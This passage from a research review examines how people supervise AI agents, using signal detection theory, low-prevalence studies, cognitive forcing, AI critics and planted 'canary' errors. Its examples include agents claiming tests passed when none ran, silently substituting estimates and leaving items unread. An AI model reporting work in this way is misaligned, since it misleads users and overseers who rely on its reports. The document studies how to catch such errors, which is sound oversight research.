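The errors that people miss in agents' work can be sorted by what a user would need to see in order to recognise them:

| Type of error | Example | Evidence that would expose it | What common displays show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported completion claim | "All tests pass", but the agent ran no tests | The test output, or the state of the system afterwards | A log of actions, in which the user has to notice that one is missing |
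| Silently substituted estimate | The estimated youth price for the aquarium | The page that each number came from | The calculation and the total, but seldom the origin of each number |
| Omitted item | A file that the agent never opened | A full list of the items, compared with those it opened | Only the items it opened |
| Unstated assumption | Treating a family as non-residents | The choice that the agent made, and the alternatives | The result of the choice, or at most an unticked box in a screenshot |
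| Wrong source | Prices from an unofficial website | The address and text of the page | Usually a link or screenshot that the user can open |

Unsupported claims and omitted items are hard to spot in a trace because a trace records what the agent did, and the user has to think of what should be there and isn't. An interface could help catch some unsupported completion claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified. This would have flagged the tests that the agent never ran, but not tests that ran and missed the defect.

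Omitted items are easy to detect only when someone knows the full set. Smyth and colleagues could identify every unread file because they had the complete list. On a recipe website, the total number of recipes may be unavailable to both the user and the interface, so the best evidence of omissions may be how far the agent scrolled or how many result pages it left unopened.

An estimate and an assumption can both appear as ordinary numbers in a calculation, but they need different checks. An estimate replaces a fact that the user could look up, so the user can spot it by its missing source. An assumption fills a gap in the request. The agent can have a good source for the non-resident price and still be wrong about whether the family are residents. Only the user can catch that error, and only if the interface shows that the agent made an assumption. Microsoft's Specification display listed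 such assumptions, but the researchers had written the list by hand.

Ordinary displays expose a wrong source better than any other error, because the page's address is often on the screen. The user still has to open the link or screenshot, know which source would be right, and care enough to act. One Magentic-UI user knew the aquarium prices were unofficial and accepted them anyway.

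## Rare errors and signal detection analysis

When a display shows evidence of an error, the user still has to decide whether it is strong enough to object. An unfamiliar web address may mean that a ticket price is wrong, or only that the aquarium sells tickets through another site. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to such decisions. The theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from their willingness to object. It also explains why catch rates from experiments with frequent errors may not hold for an agent that is usually right.

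### The four outcomes of a review

| | The user objects | The user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Caught error | Missed error |
| The output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The first row of this table gives the catch rate, H, and the second row gives the false-alarm rate, F.

The theory assumes that each review leaves the user with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but there is an overlap, because some wrong answers look fine and some correct ones look odd. The user objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve for wrong outputs and another of the same width for correct ones. Two measures then describe the reviewer:

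d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means the user needs more evidence before objecting and so accepts more readily.

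For example, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 20% of correct outputs has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Another who catches 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 4.6% of correct outputs has the same d′ but a c of 0.84. The second reviewer catches fewer errors but is just as good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Microsoft's two displays

In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the counts recovered from the published averages are 13 caught errors out of 24 with each display, and two false alarms out of 24 with the original trace but none with the new display. A rate of zero causes a problem, because z(0) is minus infinity and d′ would be infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding half a response to each count and one to each total:

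| Display | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 13.5/25 = 54% | 2.5/25 = 10% | 0.10 + 1.28 = 1.38 | 0.59 |
| New display | 13.5/25 = 54% | 0.5/25 = 2% | 0.10 + 2.05 = 2.15 | 0.98 |

These figures suggest that the new display made people better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones and more willing to accept outputs. But both differences come from two false alarms with the old display. If one of them had occurred with the new display instead, both displays would have a d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.73. If we treat the verdicts as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ is −0.7 to 2.3.

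The calculation also pools the judgments of 12 people as if they came from one reviewer, because each person judged only two wrong and two correct outputs per display. Pooling can mislead even in a large study. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one objects readily, with a 98% catch rate and 50% false alarms, and the other reluctantly, with a 50% catch rate and 2% false alarms. Their combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. A display that made people's thresholds for objecting more alike could therefore raise the pooled d′ without making anyone better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

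With the same caution, d′ and c allow a comparison with two other experiments in which about half the items were wrong:

| What people judged | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's answers, with the original trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% | 10% | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| An agent's requests, with a conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 8% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
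| Assertions about code (Kaufman and colleagues) | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The catch rates are similar, but people who judged assertions had less than half the sensitivity of those who judged the agent's answers. They caught that many errors only because they also objected to a quarter of the correct assertions. In all three experiments c is positive, so people leaned towards accepting even though errors were common.

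### How much evidence an ideal reviewer would need

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong. Suppose that an output looks suspicious in a way that is L times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. The odds that this output is wrong are then L × p/(1 − p). Objecting is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds the loss it can be expected to cause, which happens when L is greater than

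β* = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

The second factor is the payoff ratio. With two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of L is d′ multiplied by the degree of suspicion, measured from the midpoint. The best criterion, c*, therefore satisfies

ln β* = d′c*

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, β* is 1 and c* is 0 when half the outputs are wrong. When 2% are wrong, β* is 98/2 = 49. For a reviewer with the d′ of 1.38 from Microsoft's original trace, c* is then ln(49)/1.38 = 2.82. The catch rate is the share of the wrong-output curve above this threshold. It equals the share of a standard bell curve below d′/2 − c* = −2.13, which is 1.7%.

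The same method gives the results of ideal reviewing at other prevalences, with equal costs:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate, d′ = 1.38 | False-alarm rate, d′ = 1.38 | Catch rate, d′ = 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 86% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 52% |
| 5% | 7% | 0.2% | 38% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 0.02% | 23% |

This reviewer is not careless, because when errors are rare, most outputs that look suspicious are correct, and objecting to all of them would cause more mistakes than it prevented. If a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors in β* cancel out and c* returns to 0. The reviewer then catches about 75% of errors even at a prevalence of 2%, but also objects to a quarter of the correct outputs. In 1,000 runs with 20 errors, the reviewer would catch about 15 errors and raise about 240 false alarms. A user might accept that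 ratio when approving large payments but not when checking recipe lists.

The last column shows that sensitivity matters more as errors become rarer. Raising d′ from 1.38 to 2.15 adds 11 percentage points to the catch rate when half the outputs are wrong, but makes it almost 14 times as high when 2% are wrong. Microsoft's study was too small to establish that its two displays differ in sensitivity, but if they do, the difference could matter a great deal for an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

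### A thousand runs at the laboratory rates

People may not adjust their threshold as an ideal reviewer would. Suppose they kept the hit rate (13 in 24) and false-alarm rate (2 in 24) from Microsoft's original trace. In 1,000 runs with 20 errors, they would catch about 11 errors and raise about 82 false alarms, so about 12% of their objections would be right.

If missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, these users would do worse than someone who accepted everything, making about 91 mistakes (nine missed errors and 82 false alarms) instead of 20. Ignoring the time it takes, reviewing at these rates is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 7.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the average speeds in the study, 1,000 reviews would take about 57 hours, or more than five hours for each error caught.

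The new display might avoid most of these false alarms, but the study is too small to show that. It found no false alarms in 24 correct outputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so 980 correct runs could produce anywhere from none to about 140.

### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied rare errors mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and report whether it is there. Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment with simulated baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in this experiment missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50%, and 30% when it was 1%. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. According to Becker and colleagues, later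 studies also found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, c was on average 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which means that people needed more evidence before reporting a target. The average difference in d′ was only 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero, so there was no clear evidence that people became worse at recognising targets.

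The true shift may be smaller than estimated. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that no target was present.

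Agent users seldom get feedback as complete as in the visual-search experiments, so the effect could be weaker for them. But they may learn about their false alarms more often than their misses, because someone who objects to a correct answer and redoes the task discovers the false alarm but may never discover an error they missed. This could teach users that objecting is usually a waste of time, though the experiments did not test that.

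The stakes also seem to influence people less than the formula implies. Doubling the harm from a miss has the same effect on β* as doubling the odds of an error. But in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people's performance depended more on how common a target was than on the reward for finding it, although unequal rewards did help them find rare targets. So a user who knows that a wrong payment would be serious may still check too little if the agent has always paid the right amount before.

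Search experiments also give people a clearly defined target. Someone looking for a letter T knows what it looks like, but someone reviewing an agent's work may not know that a refund could be missing. The size of the low-prevalence effect in visual search is therefore a poor guide to its size when people review agents' work, although there is strong reason to expect some effect.

### Needing more evidence or stopping too soon

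Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may look at a target but need more evidence before they call it one, or they may stop searching too soon and never look at it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* names both as possible causes, and both can occur together.

Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare, which supports the idea that they stop searching early. By contrast, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to how much evidence people need before reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simpler possibility for some experiments, which is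 that people get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they have finished looking.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) complicates the dispute. It analysed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 searches for a T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the searches were followed by a question about whether the participant had been thinking about the task. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In searches that contained a T, minds wandered more in the 10% group than in the 50% group. In several analyses that accounted for mind wandering, prevalence did little to improve predictions of misses.

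Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, partly because some of the statistical models fitted almost equally well. When there was no target, people answered faster if targets were rare but more slowly if their minds had wandered, so mind wandering also can't explain why they stopped sooner when targets were rare.

A higher c does not prove that a reviewer's threshold has changed either, because early stopping can also raise c. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.38 and a c of 0 catches 75% of errors and raises false alarms on 25% of correct outputs. If the reviewer starts accepting half of all outputs unread and reviews the rest as before, both rates halve. The calculated c rises to about 0.74 and d′ falls to about 0.85, although the reviewer's threshold for the outputs they read hasn't changed.

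An agent interface needs to show the relevant screenshot sooner if users stop before reaching it, but give them a reason to take it seriously if they see it and dismiss it. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording what users opened, just as Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the tests people ran, and calculating the catch rate separately for users who saw the evidence.

### Changing how common errors seem

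People respond to how common targets seem, which can differ from how common they are. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, such as making people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It made targets seem more common by inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

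*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which in this task meant cancerous cells. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these were blasts in every group. For the other third, participants saw the correct answer after responding, and the share of blasts was 20% for some groups and 50% for others.

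When 20% of the images with feedback showed blasts, individual participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. Blasts were equally common in the images without feedback for all groups, so the feedback alone changed how people judged those images.

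The 20% groups also show that people can adjust less than an ideal reviewer would. Their approximate rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. The groups that answered yes or no earned their prizes for accuracy, so misses and false alarms counted equally, and the ideal c would be about 0.9. People who review a reliable agent may likewise catch more errors than an ideal reviewer who weighs both mistakes equally, but also raise more false alarms.

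Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 57 students, some of whom judged sets of cells in which only 10% were blasts. Those students missed 51% of the blasts on average, and majority votes among seven of them missed more. A majority vote helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of errors, a majority catches only 35% (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6). Acting on any single objection would catch 78%, but it would also mean acting on every false alarm.

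Asking for probabilities worked better than asking for yes-or-no answers. Some DiagnosUs participants estimated how likely each cell was to be a blast. These estimates tended to be too low, so the researchers used images with known answers to correct them, first for individuals and then for averages of nine people. The corrected averages missed about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms, while averages of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance of an error would normally accept the output, and the doubt would not be recorded.

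The same mechanism may affect developers whose agent has just failed visibly, although the evidence for that in the coding study was inconsistent.

### Rare errors and long watches

The low-prevalence effect is different from the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detection as a person keeps watch for a long time. Researchers measure the decrement by comparing performance on the same task early and late in a session. They measure the low-prevalence effect by comparing performance on tasks with different shares of targets, and this effect doesn't necessarily depend on how long people have been working. The two can occur together because rarity can also reduce detection in vigilance tasks.

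Vigilance experiments and screening also typically involve different tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in vigilance experiments watch for signals that soon disappear. In screening, such as mammography, the image stays until the person moves on. In North America, mammography screening involves three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened.

Watching an agent click through a browser resembles a vigilance task, because a wrong selection may be visible for only a second. Reviewing a finished trace is more like screening, since the screenshots stay available. A break might help someone who has watched for an hour, but it would not change a reviewer's belief that the agent is almost always right. An experiment could separate the effect of time on task from the effect of this belief by varying how often the agent is wrong and comparing catch rates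 early and late in each session.

### How common errors were in studies of agents

Most experiments on agents and AI-written code have made errors very common:

| Study | What people reviewed or supervised | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, live tasks | Completed attempts | 16 of 31 (52%), after supervision |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three short displays | Finished runs | Two-thirds |
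| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, controlled comparison | Finished runs | Half |
| Zhang and colleagues (HANSEL) | An agent's answers | Half |
| Hossain and colleagues | An agent's requests for approval | Half |
| He and colleagues | An agent's plans | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Yan (permission rules) | An agent's actions | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | An agent's first version of the code | Two-thirds, half of them silent defects |
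| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions about code | About half |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated runs | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Tang and colleagues | Websites | All 16, though the agent avoided 11 of the dark patterns |

If people miss more agent errors when errors are rare, as they do with targets in visual search, these studies overestimate the share of errors that users of a reliable agent would catch. They probably overestimate the false alarm rate too, since people who need more evidence before they object catch fewer errors and raise fewer false alarms.

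No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying how often an agent is wrong and measuring how often people catch its errors, and none seems to report d′ or c for people supervising agents. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes close. It varies how many AI errors participants see, but it measures how much they then bid to use the AI, not whether they recognise the errors.

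*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports d′ and c for the oversight of AI-written recommendations, but the overseers were language models. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The material always contained the evidence of the error. The researchers varied the account that came with each recommendation, from none to a detailed one with a claim that the requirement in question had been verified.

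The models caught 99% to 100% of the errors, whatever the account. But when the reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed accounts. Over the same range, d′ changed little (2.42 to 2.68) while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the main change was a greater tendency to report errors. The increase in false alarms came mostly from three of the five models. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms, but they still rose with detail in those three.

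The models' negative c contrasts with the positive values for people, but no people judged these recommendations, and the models were warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also calculate that, if half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed accounts are worth their extra false alarms only when a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 2% were wrong and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to do more than 700 times as much harm.

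The time reviews take may help explain why nobody has run such an experiment with people. At about three and a half minutes per review and a prevalence of 2%, a participant would need 29 hours to encounter ten errors. Participants in Dewis and colleagues' experiment could do 1,420 searches because each took seconds.

Approval prompts would be more practical because people can answer them quickly. If 100 participants each answered 50 requests, one of them harmful, their responses would estimate the catch rate at 2% prevalence to within about ten percentage points. A second group could answer the same kinds of requests, half of them harmful, and comparing the groups would show how much the catch rate depends on how common errors are.

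## Aids meant to help users catch more errors

Even when a display shows evidence of an error, users may accept the output without considering that evidence. Researchers have proposed several aids to counter this, such as questions that users must answer first and criticism written by a second AI model. Few have been tested on people supervising agents.

### Making people think before they accept

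A cognitive forcing function is a design that discourages people from quickly accepting an AI's answer, for instance by making them commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested what to swap, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

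One forcing design asked for a decision before it showed the suggestion, another made people wait 30 seconds, and the third hid the suggestion until they clicked a button. The three did not differ significantly, so this table combines them. It shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
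| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on the same questions. With or without forcing, people rejected the AI's wrong suggestion but picked another wrong ingredient about a quarter of the time.

Accuracy over all questions barely changed, so the averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%). If that loss is real and the rates stay the same, forcing lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

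Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its interface by satisfaction scores might remove the designs that helped most.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also describes a test of partial explanations, which show only some of the AI's solution so that people have to work out the rest. People relied on wrong answers less with partial explanations than with none, but they did so even less when shown the complete solution. A partial explanation can leave out information people need to find the error.

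### A forcing question about the agent's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to agent supervision. In it, 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered the forcing question if their group had one, and then wrote feedback. The researchers counted an error as caught if the feedback identified it.

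One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and people who considered failures accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives some reason to ask about assumptions rather than failures, but weak evidence that asking about either is better than asking nothing.

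A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to show the opposite. People who considered assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). However, this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the first, and it also reverses the order of the tasks with and without errors. This may be because the second analysis counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. If so, the question about assumptions did help, and by more than the first analysis could establish.

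Participants rated the combined exercise most helpful, although it didn't reduce overreliance significantly either. They found it more mentally demanding than the question about assumptions alone.

None of these experiments shows whether forcing keeps working over time. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mainly tested it within single sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes forcing questions for code review but warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text. For example, a developer who must give a reason for every approval might soon type "looks fine" each time.

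A gentler approach is to have the AI respond to the user's own reasoning. In *AI help me think but for myself*, participants made investment decisions with an AI that built on their stated reasons and with one that only made recommendations. Building on their reasons led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas.

### Criticism from a second model

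An AI critic is a model that reads an output and writes comments about its faults. The user can then check specific claims instead of having to think of what might be wrong, which is the stage at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study missed most of the silent defects. In early work on this method, model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025).

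In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code in ChatGPT's answers. To create errors with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

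Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code without help, taking about 50 minutes per review. They caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. One of CriticGPT's comments was that a symbolic link could get past the folder check from Perry and colleagues' security study.

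CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did, including nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false alarms. Still, compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the bugs that people had previously detected, and a larger share of its claims were correct.

The researchers tested people working with CriticGPT by giving contractors its comments as a draft to edit. The edited reviews covered serious problems more fully than reviews by people alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own reviews, but they were no more thorough than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered its claims. They may therefore also miss errors that CriticGPT misses.

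McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". Second reviewers who were given its critiques of the answers it flagged found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of them. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Comparing the two figures doesn't cleanly measure how much critiques help people, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

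The code in these tests was short and seldom resembled the changes a coding agent may make across many files. A later benchmark suggests that critics do worse on such changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. They found that the agents could not reliably catch their own missed mistakes by reviewing code.

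### What later critic studies measured

Later studies with people don't show that critics reliably raise catch rates. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged an AI's answers, and then the AI's critiques of answers. On mathematics questions, human accuracy with a small model rose only from 53% for answers to 56% for critiques. With a larger model, people's confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63 with more layers of critique, but greater confidence doesn't mean greater accuracy.

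*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies of human judges that it is hard to meaningfully help people who can already see an AI's answer and know the AI is usually right. People who supervise a good agent are normally in this position.

AI critics have become better at some kinds of review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 comments on 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers' comments were more often correct, significant and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewer. However, different AI reviewers' comments overlapped much more than different human reviewers' did, so a second AI critic may add less than its individual score suggests.

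A shared critique might also make human reviewers' ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish that the critique influenced people's judgement, but because it may have, agreement among people who review an agent's work with the same critic is weaker evidence that the work is correct.

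### Marking doubtful or consequential steps

Another way to direct users' attention is to mark the steps that most need checking, either because the agent is unsure or because a mistake there would do the most harm. For example, if the interface marked the estimated youth price for the aquarium, the user would know that the agent had not found the real one.

In the meal experiment, one of the designs without forcing showed the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. People who saw this did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

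No published experiment seems to have tested whether marking uncertain steps helps people catch errors in the traces of language-model agents. The marks would flag an error only if the agent had low confidence in that step, which is unlikely for many false claims of success. Users might also assume that unmarked steps are correct, much as they may have taken Microsoft's green check marks as proof.

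Showing users an action's consequences has better support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when shown a summary of the consequences as when shown a conventional prompt. This helps mainly with harmful actions, not with mistakes such as a misread price.

Users may also become more passive when software chooses the important moments for them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared automatically selected video highlights of an agent's behaviour with a tool for requesting clips of particular situations. The agents learned by trial and error and were not language models. People who used the request tool were better at finding the agent's faults and more willing to revise their ideas about it. Those who watched the highlights were less active and less confident.

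Recent tools for language-model agents organise traces in other ways, but their studies focus on whether people understand a run. *AgentGUI* (2026) raised accuracy on questions about traces from 80% to 93% in a study of eight people. *AgentStepper* (2026) had 12 participants look for bugs in agent programs, but the participants knew the agent had failed. *Atlas* (2026) shows the directions an agent ruled out or postponed, which ordinary traces tend to omit. In its study, 14 people used it to make sense of finished research runs. These tools might help users notice errors, but a user who can explain what an agent did may still not realise that it was wrong.

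### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose inserting known errors, or "canaries", into an agent's output during ordinary work. An organisation could give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues do not test this. Hutchison and colleagues planted bad code suggestions to measure students' attention, not to improve it. The best evidence for the idea comes from visual search, where probe trials with feedback helped people find rare targets.

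In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 real errors, adding 225 canaries would raise the share of faulty outputs from 2% to 20%. By a rough calculation, a reviewer who had the sensitivity from Microsoft's original trace and adjusted to the new error rate as an ideal reviewer would could catch about eight of the 20 real errors instead of fewer than one, but would also raise about 44 false alarms instead of almost none. Microsoft's participants spent an average of about 262 seconds on each wrong output, longer than on correct ones, so reviewing the canaries would add about 16 hours to the 57 needed for the real runs. Real reviewers may gain less, because they probably catch more errors without canaries than an ideal reviewer would.

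Canaries, which are errors planted to test reviewers, measure an individual's catch rate imprecisely. Someone who catches seven out of ten could have a true catch rate from about 40% to 89%. The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. The system must remove every canary that the reviewer misses, or a test of a payment check could send a real payment to the wrong person.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot canaries without getting better at finding real errors.

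### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues propose these aids because they believe current agent designs erode the skills people need to supervise agents. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confidently worded summaries and developers then train agents on those approvals.

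Months of supervising agents may make people worse at catching the agents' mistakes. Research on automation and AI use links heavy reliance to loss of skill and weaker critical thinking, and early evidence links writing essays with language models to reduced brain connectivity. Developers who use coding agents report fatigue, and in interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. These findings make the concern plausible, but they don't measure how much a person's catch rate falls over that time.

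*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes more direct evidence from an experiment by Balepur and colleagues. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 12 of 21 experienced users said they worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Unfamiliarity with one program is easier to fix than a general loss of skill, but either could make a silent defect harder to spot.

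Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations go well beyond this evidence. Besides canaries and forcing questions, they suggest regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. These are reasonable responses to fatigue and loss of skill, but they come from a position paper that calls for research to evaluate them. Rested users may still miss the same errors if the main problem is that they don't know what to test.

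### When checking less makes sense

Users may also have good reasons not to check. If an error does little harm or is easy to reverse, like the minor spreadsheet errors that participants in Zhou and colleagues' study fixed by hand, a careful review can take more effort than it saves. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that forcing may work for a similar reason, by making the task harder to complete with the AI.

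At the rates from Microsoft's original trace, users would spend five hours or more reviewing for each error they caught if one output in 50 were wrong, and about half an hour if one in five were wrong. Five hours is too long to spend finding a missing recipe, but it could be worthwhile before a large payment. Most of the 21 users surveyed for *Hedwig* wanted something between constant checking and none. Eleven preferred to check at important milestones, and two preferred to check only when something risky or unexpected happened.

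This reply is an argument against checking everything, which Mitchell and colleagues don't demand. They too want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. The harder disagreement is about the long run. Skipping any one check may be sensible, but someone who skips most of them may lose the skill to perform the important ones.

Unnoticed errors can also do more harm as work continues. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of those given in chains. When an agent missed a mistake, the next request started from the broken code and failed about twice as often.

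## How well laboratory studies match real use

An experiment can still be useful when its conditions differ from those of real use (low ecological validity). If people catch more errors with one display than with another under the same artificial conditions, they may well do so at work too. The catch rates are less likely to carry over, because they depend on how hard people look and what they expect to find.

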